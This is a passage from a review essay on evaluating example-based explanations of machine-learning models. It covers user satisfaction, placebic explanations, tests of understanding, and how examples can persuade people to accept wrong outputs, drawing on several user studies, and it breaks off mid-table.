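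It matters more for evaluating explanations that none of the seven qualities is faithfulness. A counterfactual is supposed to describe the model, but participants judged whether a degree would raise the woman's pay, a question about the labour market. They could not check the model, and Domnich and colleagues had altered some of the counterfactuals to widen the range of quality. Someone could therefore be fully satisfied with a counterfactual that does not match the model's behaviour.

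Completeness has a similar weakness. Domnich and colleagues cite experiments by Zemla and colleagues in which people preferred explanations that gave several causes for everyday events, even when the extra causes weren't true. Satisfaction also depends on the rater. Domnich and colleagues sorted raters into groups by their patterns of answers, and people with medical training or experience of machine learning were unevenly spread across the groups. An average over 196 people may therefore be a poor guide to what doctors want.

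### Do people like examples?

The evidence conflicts. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) invented cases in which a computer made an unwelcome decision about someone, such as refusing a loan or a promotion. In one case, Sarah doesn't qualify for the cheapest car insurance. A case-based explanation describes Claire, a customer of similar age and driving habits who had an accident the following year. Binns and colleagues compared this style with three others. One lists how strongly each fact counted for or against the person, another describes what would have to differ for the decision to change, and the third gives statistics for groups such as people of the same age.

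In one experiment, 325 people each saw one style or no explanation, and the style made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. In another, 65 people compared all four styles on the same refusal. They judged the case-based style less fair than the style that described what would have to differ, and sometimes less fair than the others. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see one style repeatedly get used to it and pay more attention to the facts of each case. One of 19 other people interviewed objected that another employee's poor performance didn't mean that the person seeking promotion would also do badly.

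Dodge and colleagues tested the same four styles of explanation on real outputs from their model of reoffending. They recruited 160 online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each rated the fairness of six predictions. Workers rated predictions explained by example as less fair than those explained by lists of influential features (p = 0.06) or group statistics (p = 0.08). Neither difference reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and both appeared only after the analysis accounted for participants' existing views on machine learning and on the use of race. Some participants complained that the examples revealed little about how the software reached its prediction. Others thought the evidence was too weak. One objected that the software had compared a woman with only 22 identical people, barely half of whom had reoffended.

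That participant had a point, since the model was right only 67% of the time. Two of the six predictions each person saw would have changed if the defendant had been of another race, and the model trained on the original data was on average only 52% confident in those. Examples look particularly unconvincing in such borderline cases, as they should. Participants rated these predictions as less fair than the others, and the gap tended to be wider with examples than with lists of influential features (p = 0.07). A low rating may therefore show that an explanation worked, because it exposed a weak prediction. Dodge later cited both studies as evidence that users seem to dislike examples, which is a stronger conclusion than the results support.

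Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, got nearly the opposite result. They showed 455 people a model's output with two explanations and asked which was better, collecting 4,970 answers. Explanations by example showed the training cases whose embeddings had the highest cosine similarity to the input's, while the alternatives highlighted parts of the input. When examples were an option, people chose them 89.6% of the time for photographs, 84.8% for heartbeat recordings and 70.9% for spoken words. They preferred an alternative only for short texts, where they chose LIME's highlighted words in 70.4% of the comparisons that included them.

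| | Binns and colleagues | Dodge and colleagues | Jeyakumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Was the process fair and the outcome deserved? | Was the way the software made the prediction fair? | Which explanation is better? |
| Subject | Unwelcome decisions about people | Predictions of reoffending | Photographs, heartbeats, spoken words, tweets |
| Examples | One similar person | Usually the share of identical people with the predicted label | Similar training cases |
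| Alternatives | Sentences about features or groups | Text about features or groups | Highlighted parts of the input |
| Attitude to examples | Less fair, mainly in direct comparison | Perhaps less fair | Better, except for text |

The studies differ too much to really contradict each other. Someone can think that Claire's file explains Sarah's premium well and still think it unfair to charge Sarah for Claire's accident. People may also object to comparisons between people that they would accept between cats. Jeyakumar and colleagues excluded tables of facts about people, the kind of data used in the other two studies, because developers usually handle such tables with simpler models.

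For sound and heartbeats, the preference for examples may also partly reflect weak alternatives. A few highlighted words are easy to read, but a highlighted stretch of a heartbeat recording means little to someone who can't read the recording. Some of the highlighting methods were designed for images, and Jeyakumar and colleagues had to adapt them to sound and heartbeats. Weak alternatives can't explain the result for photographs, though, where examples did best.

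None of the three studies used a satisfaction scale like Hoffman and colleagues'. The question in Jeyakumar and colleagues' *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020) measures which explanation people prefer but doesn't test whether that explanation is right. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, one reviewer objected that evaluating explanations is an ill-posed problem and that the study didn't address this. The conference accepted the paper as a first step.

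### Placebic explanations

If satisfaction reflects an explanation's quality, one with no content should leave people dissatisfied. Psychologists call such explanations placebic. Shymanski and colleagues trace the idea to 1970s experiments by the psychologist Ellen Langer and others, in which people accepted uninformative excuses for small inconveniences.

Later results with computers are mixed. Shymanski and colleagues cite a small study by Eiband and colleagues in which empty explanations increased trust in a nutrition app as much as real ones did. They also cite a study by Liu in which empty explanations increased trust only when the explanations seemed to come from a person. People do notice some bad explanations. Nourani and colleagues found that people thought a system was less accurate when its explanations clashed with their expectations. An empty explanation avoids this because it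 contains nothing to disagree with.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen ran two experiments to find out whether satisfaction can tell useful explanations from empty ones. In the chess experiment, which they report in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), 108 Mechanical Turk workers practised puzzles with a program that recommended moves. One group got no explanations. Another got empty ones, such as that the move was the most advantageous. The third got useful ones, such as that the move "forks the king and rook", meaning that it attacks both at once. Everyone then solved test puzzles without explanations. The score for each puzzle was

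$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}},$$

so someone who found the two right moves in 30 seconds would score 0.129.

In the pension experiment, 189 people in three groups of 63 decided when imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. The longer people wait, the higher their monthly payments, but the fewer years they receive them. After each practice case, participants saw the best age. For someone who should wait until 70, the empty explanation was that claiming at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run. The useful one was that the person would live long and should therefore claim late to get higher payments. Participants then made 18 decisions without explanations, and the researchers measured how many years each answer was from the best age.

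| Average result | No explanation | Empty | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score, practice | 0.119 | **0.130** | 0.126 |
| Chess score, test | 0.110 | 0.102 | **0.129** |
| Pension error in years, practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | **2.95** |
| Pension error in years, test | 2.87 | 3.05 | **2.52** |

In both tests, people who had received useful explanations did significantly better than people who had received empty ones, and empty explanations were no better than none. The advantage of useful explanations over none is less clear. In chess, it could have been chance. In the pension test, it was significant for the bonus payments participants earned for accuracy (p = 0.036), but not for the error in years (p = 0.073).

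The chess scores should also be read with some caution. Shymanski and colleagues discarded test attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This removed 163 of the 371 attempts and left 70 people. They wanted to keep only genuine attempts, but some discarded attempts may have come from people who tried hard and hadn't learned enough.

In the chess survey, the groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of the practice section, the program or the helpfulness of its explanations. But with about 30 people per group, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. The pension study is stronger evidence because Shymanski and colleagues tested for equality, by checking whether the data ruled out a difference of more than half a point on a seven-point scale. The data ruled out a difference that large for satisfaction with the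 program (p = 0.048). For satisfaction with the practice section, the data showed neither a difference between useful and empty explanations nor equality within half a point.

Shymanski and colleagues had also expected empty explanations to satisfy people more than no explanations, but this didn't happen in either experiment. In chess, the group without explanations gave slightly higher satisfaction ratings, perhaps because each explanation briefly blurred the rest of the screen. The experiments suggest that explanations barely affected satisfaction, not that any explanation, however empty, will please people.

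The wording of the questions further weakens the case against satisfaction. In the pension survey, two of the three statements about satisfaction with the program were about whether people had enjoyed it. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as a feeling of understanding, which is closer to other statements in the survey, such as "helped me understand the scenarios better", which was about the explanations. On those statements too, the pension data showed neither a difference nor equality between useful and empty explanations. A larger study might find that people can tell them apart when asked about understanding.

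People who made smaller errors in the pension test rated the explanations as more helpful (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.32). But they filled in the survey after seeing their error and bonus for each test decision, so those who had just earned a good bonus may have given the explanations credit for it. Satisfaction with the program had almost no correlation with performance (0.07).

Shymanski and colleagues wrote all these explanations themselves, as sentences rather than examples. The sentences also taught people how to do a task, whereas three cat pictures are supposed to justify one output, so the results carry over to examples only by analogy. The closest thing to a placebic example would be a random training picture with the predicted label, from which users would learn nothing about the model beyond the label itself. If people were as satisfied with random cat pictures as with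 the nearest ones, satisfaction would be useless for choosing a relevance metric.

### Would dissatisfied people use the system?

A defender of satisfaction can make a more modest claim, that satisfaction is necessary for a successful explanation but not sufficient. If a doctor finds the examples confusing or irritating, she will stop looking at them or abandon the system, and then their faithfulness makes no difference.

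This is plausible for people who can choose whether to use a system. It doesn't apply to a loan applicant or a defendant, who is subject to the system whether or not the explanation satisfies them. Even for voluntary users, the connection between explanations and use may be weak. Binns and colleagues cite a study of news recommendations in which readers said they wanted explanations but opened no more articles when they got them.

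Where the claim holds, it supports requiring a minimum level of satisfaction. A hospital could reasonably reject a method that its doctors can't stand. It would have much less reason to choose between two tolerable methods based on a small difference in ratings, because the higher-rated one might be less informative.

Requiring a minimum level of satisfaction also creates a bad incentive if users don't distinguish the explanation from what it reveals. The participant who complained about the 22 identical people was dissatisfied because the explanation had exposed a weak prediction. A developer who wanted better ratings could apply a label filter and show only the people who had reoffended. One of Hoffman and colleagues' statements is that the explanation lets the user judge when to trust the tool. This partly avoids the problem, because a user who has just learned to distrust a prediction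 can still agree with the statement.

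## Understanding: what people can do after seeing examples

Understanding here means what people can do after seeing an explanation, regardless of how they feel about it. Users who agree that an explanation lets them judge when to trust a tool may be mistaken. A researcher can check this by showing them some of the tool's outputs and counting how many they judge correctly.

### Three tasks and their loopholes

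Most tests of understanding use one of three tasks. The table applies them to the program that labels photographs.

| Task | Question for the user | How to do well without understanding the program |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting outputs | What label will the program give this new photograph? | Recognise the animal, if the program is usually right |
| Predicting the effect of a change | Would the label change if the cat weren't on a sofa? | Guess that small changes make no difference |
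| Detecting errors | Is the program's label right? | Recognise the animal |

Suppose the program labels 90% of photographs correctly. A participant who always gives the correct label will match the program's output 90% of the time, even if they have learned nothing about it. If the researcher chooses photographs so that the program is wrong on half of them, the same strategy will match only 50% of the time, and scoring higher requires some knowledge of the program's mistakes.

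Examples can also reveal the prediction people are asked to guess. When a program shows only neighbours with the predicted label, anyone who sees three cats beside a test photograph knows the prediction is "cat". Researchers therefore have to withhold the examples during a prediction test and measure what people learned from earlier ones.

Predicting how a change to the input will affect the model's output comes closest to knowing what the model relies on, but the score depends on which changes the researcher tries. Someone who has noticed that the model relies on sofas can't show it if every question is about fur.

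Detecting errors is the task that matters most to a doctor or loan officer, but it tests knowledge of the subject as much as knowledge of the model. A radiologist may spot a wrong diagnosis without knowing how the system reached it. Conversely, someone who knows that a program calls every animal on a sofa a cat can predict its output for a blurred picture of an animal on a sofa, but may be unable to tell whether the animal is a cat.

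### Why feeling that one understands is a poor guide

Psychologists have long known that people overrate how well they understand things like bicycles and tides until they have to explain them. They call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in users of explainable AI. Their participants played private lenders on a website where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default. A table showed 16 loan requests at a time, and each cell's colour showed how much the fact in that cell had raised or lowered the prediction. These colours are feature attributions, not examples, although participants could compare many cases side by side.

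Participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. One group of 107 people worked alone online, and another 40 worked with a moderator watching.

| Average rating after | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Taking a test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
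| Seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked for the model's prediction on a borrower, with five ranges of risk to choose from, and two asked which of three borrowers the model would rate most or least risky. Random guessing would average $6 \times \frac{1}{5} + 2 \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 1.9$ correct answers. The online group averaged 2.66 and the moderated group 2.85, so people had learned something, but less than their ratings suggested.

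Online participants' ratings of their own understanding fell only after they saw their test results, and ended up lower than before anyone had seen an explanation. People who were getting two thirds of the answers wrong apparently didn't notice during the test. In the moderated group, writing down how the model works was enough to lower the ratings, but these participants also spent more time on every task. Asking online workers to reflect on their understanding before rating it therefore may not make their ratings more accurate.

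The experiment doesn't show whether the coloured cells helped, because everyone who took the test had seen them. The scoring was also strict, since an answer one range off counted as wrong. On average, the online group was 1.22 ranges off, compared with 1.7 for guessing. Some participants may have lowered their ratings more than they needed to.

Feeling that you understand an explanation is some evidence that you do. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people found an explanation easy to understand when they had grasped what it stated outright. But people also over-interpret information that an explanation leaves unspecified, which is the problem named in the paper's subtitle. Examples leave almost everything unspecified, including whether the program matched the pictures by the ears, the fur or the sofa.

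Researchers still use ratings alone. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's perceived understanding of an AI system's decisions by about half a standard deviation, and also raised their perceived trust. Given Chromik and colleagues' results, a rise in perceived understanding can't count as evidence that people understood more.

### Typical examples against near ones

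Ford and Keane tested whether people could spot a network's errors when examples were the only explanation. They recruited 98 native English speakers online and showed them handwritten digits in Kannada script, with the network's prediction and three training images of the predicted digit. Each participant judged 36 cases drawn from six digits that the network often confuses, and the network had misread half of them. One group saw the twin system's nearest neighbours, and the other saw images that the method described earlier had picked for being typical of the predicted digit.

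| Average result | Nearest neighbours | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of right predictions, from 1 to 5 | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Rating of wrong predictions, from 1 to 5 | 2.83 | **2.49** |
| Correct judgments | 65% | **70%** |
| Mistaken judgments | 21% | **17%** |
| Seconds per case | 15.68 | **12.93** |

People who saw typical images were more sceptical of the wrong predictions and just as confident in the right ones. The differences in ratings (p = 0.003) and judgments (p = 0.008) are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are modest. Five percentage points amount to about two more correct judgments in 36 cases, and a rating of 2.49 is still near the middle of the scale. The table omits 13% or 14% of the judgments in each group, which were presumably neutral.

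The typical images helped people more than the neighbours did, even though they were farther from the test image, so nearness was the wrong criterion for choosing examples in this task. This is probably because both methods search only within the predicted class. Suppose the network misclassifies a badly written 6 as a 7. The nearest 7s in the training data are the ones that most resemble this 6, so they make the mistake look reasonable. Typical 7s differ from the test image in ways that even someone who can't read the script can see. A relevance metric that is better at finding near cases could therefore make errors harder to catch.

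None of this showed up in people's ratings of the explanations. Ford and Keane used the trust and satisfaction questionnaires of Hoffman and colleagues, and found no significant difference between the groups in trust (p = 0.153) or satisfaction (p = 0.993). Ratings of helpfulness were also similar. Both groups found the examples more helpful for right predictions (4.33 to 4.42 out of 5) than for wrong ones (3.11 to 3.27), although the choice of examples made a difference only for wrong ones. A developer who asked only about satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer either method.

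Ford and Keane didn't test a group without examples, so the study doesn't show that either kind of example is better than none. It also doesn't show whether anyone learned how the network works. Participants needed to know what a Kannada 7 looks like, and a printed chart of the digits, made without any network, might have taught them that equally well.

Other studies suggest that the chart is a serious alternative to examples. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment by Sixt and colleagues in which counterfactuals and concept-based explanations did no better than a few plain example images of each class. It also cites Hase and Bansal, who found that prototypes had no effect on people's measured understanding. Some of the surveyed studies did find gains, but from heatmaps, feature importance scores and counterfactuals.

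### Familiar objects and unfamiliar dogs

An earlier experiment did include people who saw no explanation. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people online whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. About half of them judged photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 mostly everyday categories, and the rest judged photographs of 120 breeds of dog. The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly. The last third were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to make the network mislabel them.

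Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence in it. Some people also saw a heatmap, which highlights the important parts of the picture, or the three nearest training images from the predicted class. One heatmap highlighted the most eye-catching object without using the network. The table gives the average percentage of correct judgments.

| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
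|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44 | **61.71** |
| Heatmap from GradCAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Heatmap from Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Heatmap that ignores the network | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three nearest neighbours | **76.08** | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, people did best with nearest neighbours, significantly better than with GradCAM or the heatmap that contains no information about the network. On dog images, they did significantly worse with nearest neighbours than with no explanation. GradCAM, a popular method, was hardly more useful than that heatmap.

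The group without explanations had more information than the table suggests, because every participant saw a short definition of the label and three random training images of that class before each question. The network had labelled these images correctly and with high confidence. The experiment therefore tests whether nearest neighbours help people more than random examples of the predicted class alone, a comparison that self-consistency checks should include but rarely do. Adding the neighbours improved people's judgments by 3.6 percentage points on ImageNet and worsened them by 4.5 points on dogs.

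The result for dogs fits Ford and Keane's. Most people can tell a parrot from a bee-eater when they see them together, so they notice a wrong label, but few can tell a Gordon setter from a similar mountain dog. For many altered dog photographs, the neighbours showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and people tended to accept the wrong label.

The altered photographs seem to account for most of the harm. For ordinary dog photographs, with right and wrong labels in their natural proportions, Nguyen and colleagues estimated that people shown nearest neighbours would judge 82.88% correctly. That was higher than with any other method and slightly higher than the 81.14% achieved by a simple rule that accepts every label above a certain confidence. The same examples can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on which mistakes the test includes. A hospital that wants to know whether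 examples help its doctors would have to test the doctors on the mistakes its own system makes.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw neighbours judged 76.67% correctly, and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps judged 68.00% correctly. The difference is in the same direction as before, but with so few people it adds little evidence.

### Whether automatic scores predict human performance

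Nguyen and colleagues found that three popular scores for heatmaps correlated weakly, at best, with people's accuracy. All three measure how well the highlighted area matches a box that someone has drawn around the object. The correlations were 0.15, 0.21 and 0.22 for GradCAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in the other cases. Even a correlation of 0.22 means that the score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy, which is too little for it to replace most user studies.

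This comparison used only photographs that the network had labelled correctly, so people were right whenever they accepted the label. It did not test whether the scores predict how well people catch mistakes. The scores also rate heatmaps rather than examples, so the result is only a reason for caution about examples.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on generated counterfactual cases. In the study, 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals on five questions, including whether the explanation was understandable and whether it was satisfying. The counterfactuals concerned predictions of whether a mushroom was edible, how obese a person was and whether someone had heart disease. The researchers then computed seven common metrics for each counterfactual.

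Only one metric correlated significantly with the average rating (r = 0.31). It compares how close a counterfactual is to training cases of its own class with how close it is to the other classes. The distance between the counterfactual and the original case, which many methods try to minimise, had a correlation between −0.1 and 0.1. This resembles Ford and Keane's finding that a counterfactual's clear membership in its class matters more to people than its closeness to the original case.

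The overall figures also combine datasets with opposite patterns. People preferred counterfactuals with fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, but for obesity they preferred those that changed more varied features and features that mattered more to the model. A metric tuned on one dataset could therefore favour the wrong explanations on another. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations of the metrics with several kinds of prediction model, and even the best kind did worse on average than predicting the mean rating.

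With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, and prediction models often fail on so little data. It also measured what people thought of the explanations, and Ford and Keane found with questionnaires that such opinions can stay the same when performance changes. A full counterpart to the test by Nguyen and colleagues would compare automatic scores for examples with what people can do after seeing those examples.

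### Ranges instead of single counterfactuals

Most counterfactual methods give a single case. Suppose a model values a house with 110 square metres of living space at €400,000. A point counterfactual might be that the value would drop to €350,000 if the house had 96 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range. For example, any size between 90 and 100 square metres would lower the value to €350,000 or less.

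Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two in an experiment with 236 online workers. They assigned each person to one of four conditions: no explanation, feature importance scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. In the first part, participants saw 20 houses with the model's valuation and any explanation, and estimated the true price of each. In the second part, they saw 20 more houses without either, and estimated both the true price and the model's valuation.

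Only intervals led to significantly better estimates than no explanation, and only in the first part.

| Explanation | Reduction in error compared with no explanation, in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance scores | 0.10 | 0.163 |
| Point counterfactuals | 0.12 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactuals | 0.16 | below 0.05 |

The table gives little support for preferring intervals to points, although Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are superior. The two differ by only 0.04 standard deviations, and no two types of explanation differed significantly. The results for intervals and points fell just on either side of the significance threshold.

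The first part also probably did not measure understanding of the model, because the model's valuation was on the screen and people could improve their estimates just by moving closer to it. In a third part, participants chose for each house whether to give their own estimate or use the model's. Those who had seen intervals used the model's more often than those without explanations, and people tended to make larger errors when they gave their own. Women also relied on the model more than men and made smaller errors. The advantage of intervals in the first part may therefore reflect a greater willingness to follow the model.

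The second part is a better test because participants had no valuation to follow. No group was significantly better than another at predicting the model's valuations, even after seeing 20 houses with explanations, so the experiment offers no evidence that either kind of counterfactual helped. Perhaps people can't learn a model with ten features from so few cases, whatever the explanation.

### Language models in place of human readers

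Because user studies are slow and expensive, some researchers use language models in place of human participants. In *ConSim* (2025), language models read explanations and then predict another model's output, which allows far more comparisons than a study with people. The paper presents the results as an approximation that could justify later human studies, not as a replacement for them.

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeats a user study by Celar and Byrne with seven language models in place of people. In the original study, participants saw an app's judgments on whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving, or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. They received causal or counterfactual explanations, rated how helpful these were and then predicted the app's output on new cases. The language models reproduced most of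 the original conclusions, but the results varied across models and depended on whether a model had access to its earlier answers. A researcher who doesn't already know how people would respond therefore can't tell which model's results to trust.

Two studies of other tasks are less encouraging. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept the model from simulating them accurately. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, looked at how often people would use an AI system's answer instead of looking it up. Human rates ranged from 6% to 90%, depending on the subject and how certain the system sounded. The best language model was off by 22.5 percentage points on average, only slightly better than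 the 27.2 points from assuming the same average rate everywhere. Wang and Hu tested open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and stronger ones might do better.

A language model can also act as a reader without pretending to be a person. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it helps a reader predict the effect of a change. Their system, CHIVE, searches a language model's responses for odd behaviour, such as a coding mistake. It then edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. If the model made the mistake because the names in the code were misleading, renaming them should prevent it. Researchers can check the reader's prediction against the measured result without knowing the model's true reasons in advance.

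Karvonen and colleagues used these answers to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. They gave another language model, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one had caused the other. Examples have the same limitation, since a picture of a cat on a sofa doesn't show whether the sofa mattered.

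Researchers could test examples this way too. They could ask a language model whether removing the sofa from a photograph would change the classifier's label, and compare its answers with and without the photograph's three neighbours. If the neighbours improved its answers, they would contain usable information about the classifier. If they didn't, they might lack that information, or the model might have worked out as much from the photograph alone. In the latter case, a less capable reader could still benefit from the neighbours.

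Such a test can't measure whether people would find the information, whether a tired loan officer would look at the examples at all, how long the examples take to read, or which wrong conclusions people would draw from them. A capable language model may also not need the examples. Ford and Keane's typical images helped because the participants couldn't read Kannada, but a model that can read the script could catch the network's mistakes without them.

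## Persuasion: when examples convince people of wrong answers

An explanation is persuasive if it makes people accept more of a model's outputs, right or wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones. Ford and Keane's typical images improved reliance slightly, but other explanations make people accept right and wrong answers alike.

Acceptance isn't always a sign of belief. As Sun notes, people may also follow a system to avoid responsibility for a decision.

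### When persuasion is a legitimate aim

A correct model doesn't help people who ignore it. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) cites research by Dietvorst and colleagues on algorithm aversion. People who see an automated system make a forecasting error tend to prefer their own forecasts or another person's, even when the system is demonstrably better. If a patient would ignore a system's good medical advice for this reason, an explanation that persuades them to follow it helps them.

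Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating XAI* that whether persuasion is desirable depends on the situation and on how often the system is right. A highly persuasive explanation for a poor system would probably lead to poor decisions.

Researchers have sometimes counted persuasion as a success without this condition. An early experiment by Cunningham and colleagues, which Gates, Leake and Wilkerson call seminal, supported the view that cases are convincing explanations. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) treats "persuasibility" as a quality to measure, for example through users' satisfaction and trust. An explanation could score well on both while convincing people of wrong answers.

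### A worked example

In this invented example, a model is right on 80 of 100 cases. People see its outputs with no examples, with explanation A, or with explanation B. A good decision means accepting a right output or rejecting a wrong one.

| | No examples | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, out of 80 | 60 (75%) | 76 (95%) | 66 (82.5%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted, out of 20 | 10 (50%) | 18 (90%) | 4 (20%) |
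| All outputs accepted | 70 | **94** | 70 |
| Good decisions | 70 | 78 | **82** |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates, in points | 25 | 5 | **62.5** |

Explanation A is much more persuasive than explanation B. It also leads to eight more good decisions than no examples, so it would look like a success in a study that measured only accuracy. But people who see A can barely tell right outputs from wrong ones, and they would have made 80 good decisions by accepting everything without looking. Explanation B doesn't persuade at all, since people still accept 70 outputs, but more of the outputs they accept are right.

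The benefit of A depends on how often the model is right. If $p$ is the share of right outputs, and $a_R$ and $a_W$ are the rates at which people accept right and wrong ones, the share of good decisions is

$$p\,a_R + (1-p)(1-a_W).$$

Explanation A raises $a_R$ by 0.20 and $a_W$ by 0.40, so it changes the share of good decisions by $0.20p - 0.40(1-p)$. This is positive only if the model is right more than two thirds of the time. If the acceptance rates stayed the same on harder cases, where the model is right half the time, A would reduce good decisions from 62.5% to 52.5% and B would increase them to 81.25%.

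Whether A helps also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Even when the model is right on 80 cases, A leads people to accept 8 more wrong outputs along with 16 more right ones. If accepting a wrong output is more than twice as bad as rejecting a right one, as it may be with a dose of medicine, A does more harm than good.

Some real explanations seem to work in the same direction as B. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations linked a chatbot's claims about data to the analysis steps behind them. People tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation in one experiment, and incorrect claims as less accurate in another.

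### Explanations fitted to the model or to the audience

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation is as faithful to the model as its format allows. A persuasive explanation gives up some faithfulness to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or way of thinking. For example, a researcher might approximate a complex model with a decision tree with up to 40 questions in a row. This tree is descriptive, but nobody could follow it, so the researcher might cut it off after ten questions, which makes it persuasive.

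Herman's term is broader than persuasion as defined above, because a shorter tree may help people understand a model without making them accept more of its outputs. Herman sees a danger in using people's reactions to choose between methods. People trust explanations that match their expectations, so methods that produce such explanations score well in user studies. Journals publish the methods with the best scores, and other researchers imitate those methods. Explanations could become less faithful to the models they describe without anyone intending it, especially where users' expectations are mistaken. Herman gives no experimental evidence that this happens, but the argument applies to any study that ranks explanations by how convincing people find them.

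Herman asks when it becomes unethical to manipulate an explanation to persuade users, but does not settle the question. One proposed safeguard is to produce a descriptive explanation first and adapt it to the audience in a separate step. A bank that explains its decisions with examples could first rank past customers by a relevance metric and then filter them by label, so that it at least knows which customers its explanation left out.

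### Insulin advice

Van der Waa and colleagues measured persuasion directly. Participants imagined having type 1 diabetes and used a fictitious program that advised a higher or lower insulin dose than usual before a meal. Each case listed three factors, such as planned exercise, hours of sleep and temperature.

One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a rule stating when the advice would change, for instance above a certain temperature. The third saw two past situations as similar as possible to the present one, one where the program's advice had proved correct and one where the opposite advice had. The researchers wrote these explanations by hand, so the experiments compare styles of explanation, not particular algorithms.

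The first experiment tested understanding. After 18 practice cases, 45 people predicted the program's advice in 30 new cases and named the factor that decided it. The second experiment tested persuasion with 45 other people, who learned after each practice decision whether it was correct. The program was right in 12 of the 18 practice cases, and its errors followed a pattern. For example, the true threshold for a higher dose was 26 °C but the program used 31 °C, so a careful participant could learn to distrust it on days between those temperatures. Participants then chose doses in 30 more cases while seeing the advice and any explanation that came with it.

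| Compared with advice alone | Rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the decisive factor | Better (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |
| Predicting the advice | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Feeling of understanding | Stronger (p = 0.001) | No significant difference |
| Following the advice | More often (p = 0.049) | More often (p < 0.001) |
| Choosing the correct dose | No significant difference | No significant difference |

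Examples thus persuaded people without measurably improving their understanding or their decisions. The result for rules is less certain, because it depends on leaving out one participant who followed the advice only a third of the time. Rules also made people feel they understood more without helping them predict the advice. Across all groups, how well people felt they understood had almost no correlation with how well they predicted the advice (−0.007).

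Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that both styles persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong. Their measure of persuasion counted all the advice that people followed, right or wrong, but comparing it with the number of correct decisions supports the conclusion. There were only two doses to choose from, so people chose the correct one whenever they followed right advice or rejected wrong advice. If the number of times they followed advice rose by more than the number of correct decisions, they must have followed more wrong advice. Suppose examples led someone to follow the advice in six more cases but to choose the correct dose in only two more. That person must have followed right advice four more times and wrong advice two more times.

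With only about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement in decisions. The group with examples chose the correct dose most often, although the difference could have been chance. So while the experiment is good evidence that examples persuade people, it provides little evidence that they don't also improve decisions.

### Handwritten digits that look less wrong

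*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three user studies on how examples affect people's view of a network's errors. The network read handwritten digits, and its twin system supplied the nearest training images. People who saw these examples judged the errors "less incorrect" but did not trust the network more.

Ford and colleagues describe in detail two experiments from this line of research, with 349 people in total. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each label was correct. Some saw the three nearest neighbours, while others saw three unrelated digits with their labels.

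| Average rating | Nearest neighbours | Unrelated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, first experiment | **1.82** | 1.62 |
| Wrong labels, second experiment | **1.40** | 1.24 |
| Right labels, first experiment | 4.73 | 4.67 |

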